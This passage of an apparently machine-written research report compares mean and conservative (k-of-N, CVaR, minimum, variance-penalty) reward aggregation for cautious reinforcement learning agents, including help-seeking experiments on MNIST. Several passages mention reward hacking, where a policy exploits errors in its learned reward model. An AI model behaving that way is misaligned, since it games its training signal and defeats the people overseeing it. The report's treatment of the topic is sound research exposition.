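# Testing whether a reinforcement learning agent is cautious: conservative and mean-based reward aggregation compared

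## Background: uncertain rewards, two ways to combine them, and the problem of luck

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for making a series of decisions. A program, the *agent*, takes an action, its environment responds, and the agent acts again. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard vocabulary. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action based on the agent's current state. A *reward function* assigns a number to taking an action in a given state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so the agent's behaviour depends on what the designer put in the reward function and what the designer forgot to include.

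*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the forgetting with a robot that encounters lava. An engineer expects the robot to cross only lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for reaching its target quickly and for keeping off the grass. Her terrain classifier has no training examples of lava, so its output there is meaningless and the reward for driving in could be anything. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same driving on every lawn and path where she tested the robot, so her tests cannot show whether she meant to include that penalty. Situations that the reward data from training cover, such as grass and dirt for this robot, are *familiar*, and situations they don't cover, such as lava, are *novel*.

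In much current work, a neural network learns the reward function from examples instead of a person writing it by hand. The examples might be people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The learned function, called a *reward model*, predicts the reward of an action or outcome. The lava problem also arises here, because many different networks can fit the same examples and still disagree about other cases.

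An agent can retain that disagreement as a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over reward functions. A *sampled reward function* is one draw from it. The exact belief is usually infeasible to compute for inputs such as images, so researchers use an *ensemble* instead. They train the same kind of network several times on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples each time. The networks give similar predictions in familiar situations and more scattered ones in novel situations. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) treats each trained network as one draw from the belief. It uses 2,000 networks for its image tasks, while *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) normally uses five language-model reward models.

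The spread of an ensemble's scores is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. If every member overrates long answers, the members will agree on too high a score for a long, bad answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Detecting such an error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

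### Not knowing the die, not knowing the roll

Suppose someone receives a die that may be loaded. The next roll is uncertain for two reasons: rolls are random even when a die is known to be fair, and the owner does not know how this die is weighted. After a thousand rolls the odds would be fairly clear, but the next roll would still be unpredictable. Researchers call the randomness of the roll *aleatoric* uncertainty ("relating to chance") and the ignorance about the weighting *epistemic* uncertainty ("relating to knowledge"). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains these terms and criticizes machine-learning researchers for using them incoherently.

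Researchers disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) imagine a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two hypotheses, one that the answer is certainly yes and one that it is certainly no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but near zero if measured by how many remain. This report uses the first measure because work on reward ensembles relies on disagreement.

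Measuring ignorance separately from noise is also harder than it looks in the die example. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which standard estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. An agent built to respond to ignorance might therefore be responding to noise. One way to avoid this problem is to test for caution in tasks where the rewards involve no chance. Mohammedalamen and colleagues do this in most of their image tasks, where the image and the action together determine the reward, so hedging can only come from ignorance.

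### Three agents and several rules

The *single-estimate baseline* maximises return under one estimated reward function and ignores uncertainty. *Mean aggregation* uses the whole belief about the reward, maximising return under the average of the sampled reward functions. *Conservative aggregation* also uses the whole belief, but gives extra weight to low estimates or subtracts a penalty when the estimates disagree.

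Mean aggregation mostly does not take uncertainty into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over a belief about the reward function is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function, so the spread of the belief does not affect the decision. Coste and colleagues do not call the mean conservative, because one ensemble member with a badly inflated estimate can pull up the average, and the policy can then exploit that member's error.

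Averaging still helps, because errors specific to one ensemble member partly cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why averaging reward models mitigates *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its measured reward by exploiting errors in the reward model. A mean-aggregation agent can therefore outscore the single-estimate baseline without being cautious. To isolate the effect of caution, an experimenter needs an *averaging control*, an agent that has the same belief as the conservative agent but combines rewards by taking the plain mean.

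The simplest conservative rule is the minimum, which scores a policy by the lowest value that any sampled reward function gives it. Coste and colleagues like it because it has no setting to tune and protects the policy as long as at least one sampled function does not overestimate the reward, but they add that its pessimism can reduce performance. In a task with many steps, the agent can either find the one reward function that is worst for its whole route or take a new minimum at every step, which is more pessimistic because the worst function may differ from step to step. The step-by-step version was substantially more robust in the lava world of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suspect that it works better when the agent's belief about the reward is rough, since no single sample has to contain the worst case for every type of terrain.

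A milder rule, called *k-of-N*, averages only the worst few cases. In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, Chen and Bowling (2012) draw N candidate versions of the task from the belief, rank them by how well the policy does in each, and judge the policy by its average return in the k lowest. When only the reward is uncertain, the candidates are N sampled reward functions. Setting k equal to N gives mean aggregation, while 1-of-N with a large N approximates the worst case. With many samples, the rule also approximates conditional value at risk (*CVaR*), a measure from finance that averages the outcomes in a chosen worst share of cases. For example, 50-of-1,000 is roughly the average over the worst 5%.

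Other researchers start from the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement. Coste and colleagues subtract the variance of the members' estimates, multiplied by a coefficient they choose. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, subtract the standard deviation.

### Safe, Bold and ten possible worlds

An invented example shows how these rules can favor different options. An agent in a novel situation has two options, and its belief consists of ten equally likely sampled reward functions. *Safe* returns 3 under all ten, while *Bold* returns 10 under seven and −8 under the other three.

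| Rule | Safe | Bold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (10-of-10) | 3 | 4.6 | Bold |
| Median | 3 | 10 | Bold |
| 8-of-10 | 3 | 3.25 | Bold |
| 7-of-10 | 3 | 2.3 | Safe |
| 3-of-10 | 3 | −8 | Safe |
| Minimum | 3 | −8 | Safe |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 3 | −3.6 | Safe |

The median, which Eisenstein and colleagues also try, is unaffected by how bad the three bad cases are and gives Bold an even higher score than the mean does. The 8-of-10 rule is conservative by definition, yet it leads to the same choice as the averaging control. Whether extra weight on bad cases changes behaviour depends on the size of that weight and how bad the cases are.

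The worst-case choice also depends on where each reward function puts its zero. Adding a constant to every option under one reward function doesn't change that function's preferences, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it can change the result of worst-case planning. Suppose a designer shifts each of the ten functions so that Bold scores 0. Safe then scores −7 under seven of them and +11 under three, so its minimum is −7 and the minimum rule switches to Bold. Mean aggregation still chooses Bold, which stays 1.6 ahead on average. A worst-case agent therefore needs a sensible reference point before its choices can be interpreted as cautious. In the lava experiments, the best of several candidate reference points was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training.

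A test in a single world is more likely to favour a less cautious agent than a conservative one. In such a test, one of the ten reward functions is the true one, the tester runs both agents in that world, and the agent with the higher return wins. The mean-aggregation agent chooses Bold and the conservative 3-of-10 agent chooses Safe, so the mean-aggregation agent wins in seven of the ten possible worlds, by 10 to 3. The single-estimate baseline has a smaller advantage. If its one reward function is drawn at random from the ten, independently of the true one, it beats the conservative agent 49% of the time, loses 21% of the time and ties the other 30%.

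Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem. A thousand runs would average out die rolls, but the true reward function is the same in every run, so the tester gets a precise measurement of only one world. A win for the conservative agent doesn't prove much either. In a bad world it earns 3 against −8, but so would a single-estimate agent that happened to learn one of the three pessimistic reward functions, or a machine that can only take Safe. A good score cannot show that an agent is cautious, because the score depends on which world turned out to be real, while caution is about how the agent handles uncertainty.

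Bold is the better option on average, and someone who faced many unrelated gambles of this kind and could absorb the losses should take it. Chen and Bowling consider a different case, a treatment policy chosen from trial data. The policy with the best expected result, whether under a single estimated model or averaged over many, may still turn out badly for a substantial minority of patients. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, compare a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the robot needs much less caution. The cautious choice here gives up 1.6 points of expected return, and evidence that an agent is cautious does not show that its caution was worth that loss.

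### A working definition of caution

Mohammedalamen and colleagues begin by observing that people in unfamiliar surroundings ask for supervision if they can get it, choose the option whose outcome they are sure of when two look equally promising, and prefer places where mistakes have minor consequences. From this they derive a working definition of caution as risk aversion towards the epistemic uncertainty that remains after the agent has learned from repeated interaction with its environment.

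The word "remains" matters because the definition is meant for agents that train with rewards and are then used without them, such as a self-driving car trained on dry roads that now encounters snow for the first time. In a classic puzzle from the planning literature, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and a careful agent listens to find out which one before opening either. An agent that is still uncertain about its reward function after training cannot resolve its doubt this way, because it receives no more rewards to learn from. It has to act on the belief it already has.

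The definition does not count a merely passive agent as cautious. If the two options appear in a familiar situation, where the training data lead all ten reward functions to give Bold a return of 10, every rule in the table picks Bold, but a passive agent still takes Safe. A convincing test therefore needs familiar situations as well as novel ones. In novel situations, caution is harder to distinguish from passivity. Risk-averse planning steers the robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues away from lava, but they concede that it would also steer the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car so careful that it never merges onto a busy highway. The definition sets no threshold at which caution becomes excessive, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave the choice of k and N to whoever deploys the system.

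Dislike of chance is a different trait. Suppose Bold were replaced with a lottery whose odds the agent knows, a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of −8, and all ten reward functions agreed on those payoffs. The numbers are the same as before, but the expected return is now 4.6 under every sampled reward function. Because the k-of-N rule compares expected returns across reward functions, and these are all equal, an agent using it takes the lottery for any k. An agent averse to bad outcomes themselves might well refuse it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues object on these grounds to risk-sensitive methods that track the whole spread of possible returns without separating its sources, because such methods would avoid anything random, however well understood. Methods that guard only against randomness have the opposite problem, since in a task without randomness they behave just like an agent that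 trusts its best guess.

Conservative aggregation is part of an agent's design and does not guarantee caution, which experimenters have to look for in the agent's behaviour. In a footnote to the first version of their paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) warn that a policy that is robust to epistemic uncertainty will behave cautiously only if the belief is of the right kind. If none of the ten sampled reward functions had given Bold a low return, an agent using the minimum rule would have chosen Bold whether or not there was lava.

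They look for it in several ways. Some count the agent's actions in novel situations, such as how often it takes a *help action*, which gives a small known reward and represents asking for help. Others compute a policy's return under many sampled reward functions, so that the results include the three bad worlds as well as the seven good ones. Studies of language models often withhold a *judge reward* from the agent and use it only to score the policy. Comparisons with the single-estimate baseline and the averaging control help separate the effect of caution from the effect of a better reward estimate.

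## What theory predicts about the two rules

Some differences between mean and conservative aggregation follow from arithmetic, before anyone trains an agent. Under a given policy, the agent visits each state and takes each action there some expected number of times, with later visits counting for less because of discounting. Multiplying these visit counts by the rewards and adding up the products gives the expected return, which Brown and colleagues write in this form:

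return = sum over states s and actions a of visits(s, a) × reward(s, a)

A policy's average return over ten sampled reward functions equals its return under the average of those functions. The visit counts depend on the policy and on how the environment responds, but not on the reward function, so all ten returns use the same counts. Multiplying those counts by each set of rewards and averaging the results therefore gives the same number as multiplying them once by the average rewards.

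The spread of the belief therefore has no effect on a mean-aggregation agent. In the earlier example, seven reward functions gave Bold a return of 10 and three gave it −8, for a mean of 4.6. If all ten gave it 4.6 instead, the agent would behave exactly as before, even though it would no longer be uncertain about Bold's return.

The equality holds only if the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions. If the agent is also unsure what its actions lead to, the visit counts vary along with the rewards. Chen and Bowling note that the best policy for the average environment can then differ from the policy with the best average return.

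### Measuring the worst cases

The simplest measure of bad cases is a percentile called *value at risk*, the return that a policy matches or beats in a stated share of cases. Bold returns 10 under seven of the ten reward functions, so its value at risk at the 60% level is 10. The three bad cases don't affect this value, which would still be 10 if they were −8,000 instead of −8. Value at risk is also NP-hard to optimise in general, so no known method handles large problems efficiently.

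CVaR avoids both problems by averaging everything in the worst share. For Bold, the worst 40% of cases are the three returns of −8 and one return of 10, which average −3.5. A common textbook definition, the average of all returns at or below the value at risk, works for smooth distributions but fails here. All ten of Bold's returns are at or below 10, so that definition would give 4.6, the plain mean. Brown and colleagues use a formula that also works for a finite set of samples. With q for the worst share and σ for a trial threshold, it reads:

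CVaR = the maximum over σ of [σ − (1/q) × average of max(0, σ − return)]

For Bold with q = 0.4, the best threshold is 10. Three cases in ten fall short of it by 18, so the average shortfall across all cases is 5.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives 13.5, and subtracting that from the threshold gives the correct value, −3.5.

The k-of-N measure of Chen and Bowling computes nearly the same quantity by sampling. Because its N reward functions are drawn at random, there is no sharp cutoff between cases that count and cases that don't. For example, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 both target the worst 20% of cases. But 1-of-5 puts about a third of its weight on cases outside the worst 20%, since the lowest of five draws is often not very low, while 10-of-50 puts only about 11% there. How cautious the rule is therefore depends on N as well as on the ratio k/N.

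Chen and Bowling also prove a more general result about rules that assign a weight to every percentile of outcomes. If the weights never increase from the worst percentile to the best, and change smoothly apart from a limited number of jumps, an algorithm can efficiently find a nearly optimal policy when only the rewards are uncertain. The mean, CVaR and every k-of-N rule have weights that never increase. Value at risk violates this condition because it puts all its weight on one percentile and none on the worse ones.

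### Computing a k-of-N policy

This measure is awkward to optimise because the k worst reward functions depend on the policy. A change that improves the policy on the current k can make other reward functions the worst. Chen and Bowling treat the problem as a game. Chance draws N reward functions, an adversary picks the k that are worst for the agent's policy, and chance selects one of those. The agent acts without being told which one. A policy that is optimal against this adversary is also optimal under the k-of-N measure.

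To solve the game they use counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for games with hidden information. The *regret* of an action is the extra return the agent would have earned by taking it in place of following its current policy. In the version for uncertain rewards, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with a policy that takes every action with equal probability.
2. Draw N reward functions from the belief.
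3. Compute the current policy's return under each one and keep the k with the lowest returns.
4. For each state, compute every action's regret under those k reward functions, and add it to that action's running total.
5. Form a new policy that takes each action with probability proportional to its running total, ignoring negative totals.
6. Go back to step 2 with fresh draws.

Suppose the agent chooses between Safe and Bold with the 3-of-10 rule, and the draw consists of the ten reward functions themselves. The starting policy takes each option half the time, so it earns 6.5 under the seven good reward functions and −2.5 under the three bad ones. The rule keeps only the three bad ones. Under those, Safe would have earned 3, a regret of +5.5, and Bold −8, a regret of −5.5, so the second policy takes Safe every time. Mean aggregation would have kept all ten reward functions, and Bold, which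 averages 4.6, would have had the positive regret.

The ensemble in *Learning to Be Cautious* is large because each round draws new reward functions. The most conservative agent needs 20 of them in each of 100 rounds, which requires 2,000 networks.

Chen and Bowling proved that the method converges for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues extended the proof to tasks that continue indefinitely. Let U be the largest possible size of a reward, A the number of actions, γ the discount factor and T the number of rounds. With the update in step 5, their result says that with probability at least 1 − p, the best policy among the T rounds falls short of the optimal k-of-N value by at most:

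2U√A / ((1 − γ)√T) + 4U√(2 ln(1/p) / T)

The shortfall goes to zero slowly, since halving it takes four times as many rounds. In the simplest image task there are 11 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and no later steps to consider. With 100 rounds and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1.64, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the whole range of rewards. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 108,000 rounds. The bound also applies to the best policy in the sequence, and a weaker version applies to one picked at random, but the experiments use the last policy. Real performance may be much better than the bound, but the evidence that 100 rounds are enough has to come from the agents' behaviour.

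The efficient version also assumes that the agent knows the *transition probabilities*, the chances of ending up in each possible next state after an action. An agent that is unsure of them learns something every time it moves, so a good policy may need to take its whole history into account. If only the reward is uncertain and the agent receives no rewards while acting, it learns nothing relevant from its history and can decide from its current state and the time. By Chen and Bowling's formulas, for a task with nine states, three actions and three steps, the algorithm has 27 decision points if only the rewards are uncertain and 6,813 if the transitions are uncertain too.

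### When should the agent ask for help?

In that simplest image task, the agent sees a picture and can either give one of ten digit labels or take the help action. The reward is 1 for the right label, 0 for a wrong label, and always 0.25 for help. Suppose the picture shows a shoe, and a share p of the reward models predict a reward of 1 for one particular label while the rest predict 0. How large must p be before the agent prefers that label to help?

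Under mean aggregation the label is worth p, so the agent guesses once p exceeds 0.25. Under 1-of-20 the label is worth 1 only if all twenty sampled models predict 1 for it, which happens with probability p^20, so the agent guesses once p exceeds about 0.93. Under 5-of-10 the five lowest predictions include a 1 only when at least six of the ten models predict 1. Calculating the label's expected value from the binomial distribution gives a threshold of about 0.60.

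| Rule | Share of models needed to prefer the label | Share needed under exact CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 (mean) | 0.25 | 0.25 (all cases) |
| 5-of-10 | 0.60 | 0.625 (worst 50%) |
| 1-of-10 | 0.87 | 0.925 (worst 10%) |
| 1-of-20 | 0.93 | 0.96 (worst 5%) |

The last column shows that, with so few draws, the blurred boundary makes each conservative rule somewhat less cautious than the CVaR it approximates.

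If 80% of the models favour one label, the first two agents in the table guess and the last two ask for help. On a clear picture of a digit, perhaps 99% of the models agree. The label's value under 1-of-20 is then still 0.82, and all four agents give that label.

Mean aggregation ignores how widely the predictions for one action vary, but in this task it still responds to disagreement about which label is right, because that disagreement lowers every label's average. If the models divide evenly among five labels, for example, each label averages 0.2, and the averaging control asks for help. A single-estimate baseline guesses when its one model confidently favours a label. So when a conservative agent asks for help more often than the single-estimate baseline, some of the difference may come from averaging.

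The thresholds assume that every model predicts a reward of 0.25 for help, even on a picture unlike anything in the training data. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that this is plausible because training procedures often favour small weights, the multipliers inside a network. Since help always gives the same reward, a network can predict it with a single constant and shrink the weights that would make the prediction depend on the picture. The models then all predict the same reward for help on any picture. This requires enough training data to show that the reward is constant.

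### Hedging in place of asking

The table compares help with one fixed label, but a policy can also randomise. Suppose half of the models label a picture 3 and the other half label it 8. Always answering 3 gets a reward of 0 under half the models, and its value under 1-of-20 is about one in a million. Flipping a coin between 3 and 8 has an expected reward of 0.5 under every model, so its value is 0.5 under every k-of-N rule, twice the value of help.

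If the models divide evenly among m labels, choosing among those labels at random guarantees an expected reward of 1/m. This is more than the reward for help when m is two or three, the same when m is four, and less when m is five or more. The averaging control switches to help at the same point, since each label's average reward is also 1/m. A tester who only counted help actions could therefore find no difference between the two agents on such pictures, because the conservative agent's caution would show up as random choice among the labels.

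The high thresholds in the table thus apply when the dissenting models reward many different labels or none at all. If 80% of the models rewarded only 3 and the other 20% rewarded only 8, choosing between the two by coin flip would still guarantee an expected reward of 0.5, and even the 1-of-20 agent would have no reason to ask for help.

It is debatable whether a coin flip counts as caution. The agent's chance of being right about this one picture is 50% whether it flips a coin or always says 3. Flipping a coin replaces ignorance about the reward with ordinary chance, which fits the working definition of caution, but someone who has to act on the answer might much prefer that the agent ask for help. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, raises a practical objection to randomised policies in general, which is that leaving part of the decision to a random-number generator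 may be hard to explain to practitioners when the actions are medical treatments.

An agent that knows the reward function never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Under conservative aggregation, the best policy may have to randomise. In a machine-maintenance task, Brown and colleagues found that the policy with the best conditional value at risk (CVaR) chose at random whether to repair machines of intermediate age.

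### The worst step and the worst policy

Taking the minimum reward across models at each step can give a total lower than the return under any single reward model. For example, one model might give the two steps of a route rewards of 1 and 0, while a second gives them 0 and 1. The route earns a total of 1 under either model, so its worst-case return is 1. The stepwise minimum uses the second model's 0 for the first step and the first model's 0 for the second step, which gives a total of 0.

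This difference can reverse a decision. If the agent could ask for help at both steps, with a reward of 0.25 each time, the total would be 0.5. An agent that uses the whole-policy minimum would take the route, while one that uses the per-step minimum would ask for help twice. A tester who counted help actions would find the second agent more cautious, but its extra caution guards against a combination of rewards that it believes is impossible.

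Research on uncertain transitions has run into the same problem. *Rectangularity*, the assumption that an adversary may choose the worst case independently for each state and action, makes planning easier. However, *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that it can produce overly conservative policies, and that this led researchers to propose weaker versions. The per-step minimum makes a similar assumption about rewards, and it also makes planning easier because the problem still splits into separate steps that standard methods can handle. The whole-policy minimum does not split this way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest linear programming to solve it. The k-of-N rule for tasks with many steps ranks reward functions by the return of the whole policy, so it avoids the phantom zero in the example.

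### One formula for three rules

Language-model researchers mostly use the minimum or a penalty for disagreement, and they have tended to choose between them by trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules and the mean from one formula. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training of language models with a reward model learned from people's judgements.) If r is a model's score for an answer, the answer's conservative value is:

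−β × ln(average over the models of e^(−r/β))

This is the *entropic risk measure* from mathematical finance. The exponential gives low scores extra weight, and the positive number β controls how much. Hahami and colleagues obtain the formula by imagining an adversary who can shift probability towards the pessimistic models, with a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When β is very large, the penalty prevents almost any shift, and the value approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the penalty nearly vanishes, all the probability moves to the lowest score, and the value approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the value is exactly the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with that weight.

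For other distributions the penalty is only an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. Suppose eight models in an ensemble score an answer 1 and two score it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Penalty weight, 1/(2β) | Entropic value | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Near 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 1/6 | 3 | −0.73 | −1.32 |
| Near 0 | Very large | −1 | No lower limit |

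With a weight of 3, the penalised score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.64 = −1.32, which is lower than the score from any member of the ensemble. (Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by nine instead of ten, which would make the score −1.53.) An agent using this penalty would therefore prefer an answer that all ten models score at −1.2, even though every model scores that answer lower than the first. No reweighting of the models would rank the second answer higher. In this ensemble, the penalised score falls below the minimum at any weight above 2.5, which is far more than the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used when picking the best of many sampled answers. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty is instead slightly less cautious than the exact formula.

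The penalty is also unreliable because small ensembles estimate the variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. They still recommend the penalty as a default, because the exact formula depends on finer features of the distribution, and a small sample gives even worse estimates of those.

The derivation can also produce an optimistic rule. If e^(r/β) stands for the probability that an answer is optimal, and the agent averages this over its belief, the same algebra gives β × ln(average of e^(r/β)). This is never below the mean reward, so disagreement about an answer's reward makes the answer more attractive. An agent can represent its uncertainty properly and become bolder because of it, so caution also requires a choice about how to use the belief.

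### Is the extra weight justified?

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, favours the mean. The average includes Bold's possible return of −8 at its full 30% probability, and Bold still has a higher mean return than Safe. If the rewards correctly measure how good or bad the outcomes are, giving the bad ones extra weight counts them twice. A designer who thinks a wrong label is dangerous should set its reward to −5 instead of 0, and the mean-aggregation agent will then ask for help more often. The 1-of-20 agent, by contrast, may choose help, with a reward of 0.25, over a label with an expected reward of 0.9.

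One reply is that the belief may be wrong. Bold's advantage disappears once the probability of a bad world exceeds 39%, and an ensemble of networks is hardly precise enough to distinguish 30% from 40% in a situation none of them has encountered. The error may also be biased, since training steers the agent toward whatever the reward models overrate. The entropic formula accounts for errors in the belief by letting an adversary alter it. A defender of the mean can answer that a bad belief should be improved, and Brown and colleagues mention statistical techniques for limiting the harm from a poor starting belief. Conservative aggregation can't replace a better belief anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method needs a starting belief that gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

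Another reply concerns losses that nobody can reverse or average out. A hundred independent gambles like Bold would return about 460 in total, give or take roughly 80, compared with 300 for Safe. But an agent that misjudges its reward function makes the same mistake every time. If it takes Bold a hundred times under one unknown reward function, it ends up with either 1,000 or −800, and the chance of −800 is still 30%. Expected-utility theory can accommodate this too, if the rewards reflect how bad a total of −800 really is. Learned rewards may not, because they come from familiar situations that probably included no disasters.

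The third reply is that many people dislike unknown odds as such, a preference called *ambiguity aversion*. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain this, since red and black cannot both have a chance below one half. Conservative aggregation reproduces the preference. One argument against this preference is that someone who flips a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mixture.

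None of these replies establishes how much weight the worst cases should get. Brown and colleagues let the user choose that weight in a linear programme that balances the mean against CVaR.

### Predictions for experiments

The theory mainly predicts that agents should become more cautious in novel situations as k/N falls. Lowering k with N fixed, or raising N with k fixed, reduces the value of any option whose return varies across the reward functions, but doesn't affect options whose return is the same under all of them. In the image task, the agent should therefore ask for help more often as the setting changes from 10-of-10 to 5-of-10, 1-of-10 and 1-of-20, except where it can hedge between two or three labels.

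In familiar situations, changing k/N should make little difference. If nearly all the models give the same label a reward close to 1, that label wins under every rule in the table.

The size of the effect should also depend on how many pictures the k-of-N rule uses to judge a policy at once. If it uses thousands, a reward model that scores one guess lower than the other models do may score the next one higher. The models' totals will then differ less than their scores for a single picture, and the worst of twenty totals may be close to the average. Agents should therefore ask for help less often when the algorithm ranks reward models over a whole set of novel pictures than when it ranks them separately for each picture.

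Finally, caution should disappear if the models have too little data to learn the reward for help. Their reward estimates would then differ for help as well as for the labels, so a lower k/N would not particularly favor choosing help.

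## Counting actions in one-step tasks

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested the theory's predictions with pictures, in tasks where each decision stands alone and has no later consequences.

The experimenters trained 2,000 networks on the 60,000 training pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then gave the resulting agents 10,000 pictures of clothing and shoes, and 20,800 pictures of handwritten letters. Nobody has defined a reward for these novel pictures, such as what an agent should get for labelling a boot 7. An agent therefore can't get a good score by luck, as it could in a test with one true reward function. The experimenters can only count the actions it chooses, which shows how it handles its uncertainty but not whether its choices would have been rewarded.

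The four k-of-N policies were 1-of-20, 1-of-10, 5-of-10 and 10-of-10, the last of which is the averaging control. The single-estimate baseline consists of 2,000 policies, each of which takes the action its own network scores highest. Reporting their average keeps the comparison from depending on one unusual network.

The algorithm ran for 100 rounds, and the experimenters repeated it ten times for each setting. The repeats used the same 2,000 networks in a different order. A 1-of-20 run uses all 2,000, so a repeat changes only which networks appear together in a round. Close agreement between runs shows that this grouping makes little difference, but it doesn't show that a newly trained ensemble would behave the same way. The policies' values levelled off fairly early in each run, which suggests that 100 rounds were enough.

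### Asking for help

In the basic task, which comes from the theoretical example, a correct label earns a reward of 1 and asking for help earns 0.25. The 1-of-20 algorithm's help rate depended heavily on whether it evaluated a policy over the whole set of novel pictures or separately for each picture.

| Novel pictures | Single-estimate baseline | 1-of-20, whole set | 1-of-20, image by image |
|---|---|---|---|
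| Clothing | about 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |

Per image, 1-of-20 asked for help 46 times as often as the baseline on clothing and 69 times as often on letters. The ratio is higher for letters only because the baseline's rate there was close to zero. The gap in percentage points is larger for clothing, at about 87, than for letters, at about 67.

These counts rule out the explanation that any agent trained on digits would ask for help when it saw a boot because asking had always earned a reward. Every network in the baseline had learned from the same rewards, yet the baseline almost never asked for help. A single network makes ten other predictions for each picture, and if any of them exceeds its prediction for help, the policy guesses.

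The comparison doesn't yet show that extra weight on the worst cases produced the difference, because 1-of-20 also used many more networks. The results for the letters suggest how much averaging contributes. When the algorithm judged policies over the whole set, the help rate was 3% for 10-of-10 and 6% for 1-of-20, compared with 1% for the baseline. Averaging alone therefore tripled the baseline rate, and conservative aggregation then doubled the result, adding only 3 percentage points.

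The image-by-image evidence is much stronger. The averaging control keeps every sampled reward function instead of selecting the worst cases, so it should act the same way in both regimes. On the digit test pictures, its results in the two regimes match to two decimal places. The 68% on letters should therefore be compared with a control rate of about 3%.

### One picture or ten thousand

A small example shows why the regimes differ so much. Suppose an agent sees a shirt and a shoe and has two reward models. One predicts a reward of 1 for the agent's guess about the shirt and 0 for its guess about the shoe, while the other predicts the reverse. If the agent uses the lower prediction for each picture, both guesses are worth 0, and it asks for help twice. If it first adds each model's predictions for the two pictures, guessing earns 1 under either model and asking earns 0.5, so it guesses twice.

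With thousands of pictures, the network with the lowest total may still make an ordinary prediction for any one boot. If the algorithm judges each picture separately, it can find the networks most pessimistic about that boot. Mohammedalamen and colleagues say this exaggerates the effect of robustness.

Which regime is right depends on the use. An agent that will label thousands of pictures, and whose owner cares only about the total, can let its misjudgements of different pictures offset each other. The image-by-image regime represents a single crucial decision, so the 89% figure describes an agent that treats each picture as the only one it will ever see. This agent also takes more computation to run, since the algorithm has to compute a new policy for every picture.

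### Which letters prompt a request

The counts for each letter show whether the agent asks indiscriminately. The table gives rounded frequencies for 1-of-20 in the image-by-image regime, averaged over upper and lower case.

| Letter | Asks for help | Most common digit label |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0% | 0 (100%) |
| S | 10% | 5 (80%) |
| I | 20% | 1 (80%) |
| L | 30% | 1 (70%) |
| Z | 30% | 2 (70%) |
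| H | 50% | 4 (30%) |
| J | 90% | 5 (10%) |

The published descriptions of this pattern conflict. In their main text, Mohammedalamen and colleagues write that 1-of-20 tends not to ask about letters that resemble digits (o, s, i, l, j and z). In an appendix, they write that the policies are more likely to ask about these six letters. The frequencies support the main text for every letter except J, which has a help rate as high as that of any letter. In another appendix passage, they write that 1-of-20 asks for help on most letters even in the whole-set regime, but its help rate in that regime is 6% overall and about 20% for J, the highest of any letter.

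This selectivity is evidence that the agent does not ask at random or about everything outside the training set. It also shows a limit of the method, because the agent responds to disagreement between its networks and has no separate way to notice that a picture is not a digit. On the letter O, the networks all score 0 highest, so even 1-of-20 never asks. If the right response to a letter were to ask, the agent would be confidently wrong, and putting more weight on the worst cases could not prevent it. Such a mistake is a simple example of an error shared by the whole ensemble, which Afrin and Shihab prove the ensemble's scores cannot reveal.

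Averaging counts over many pictures also hides whether an agent hedges between answers on a single picture. On H, 1-of-20 asks half the time, answers 4 about 30% of the time and answers 6 about 20% of the time. It may randomise between 4 and 6 on the same picture, as theory predicts when the models split between two labels, or it may answer 4 on some pictures and 6 on others.

### The price on familiar digits

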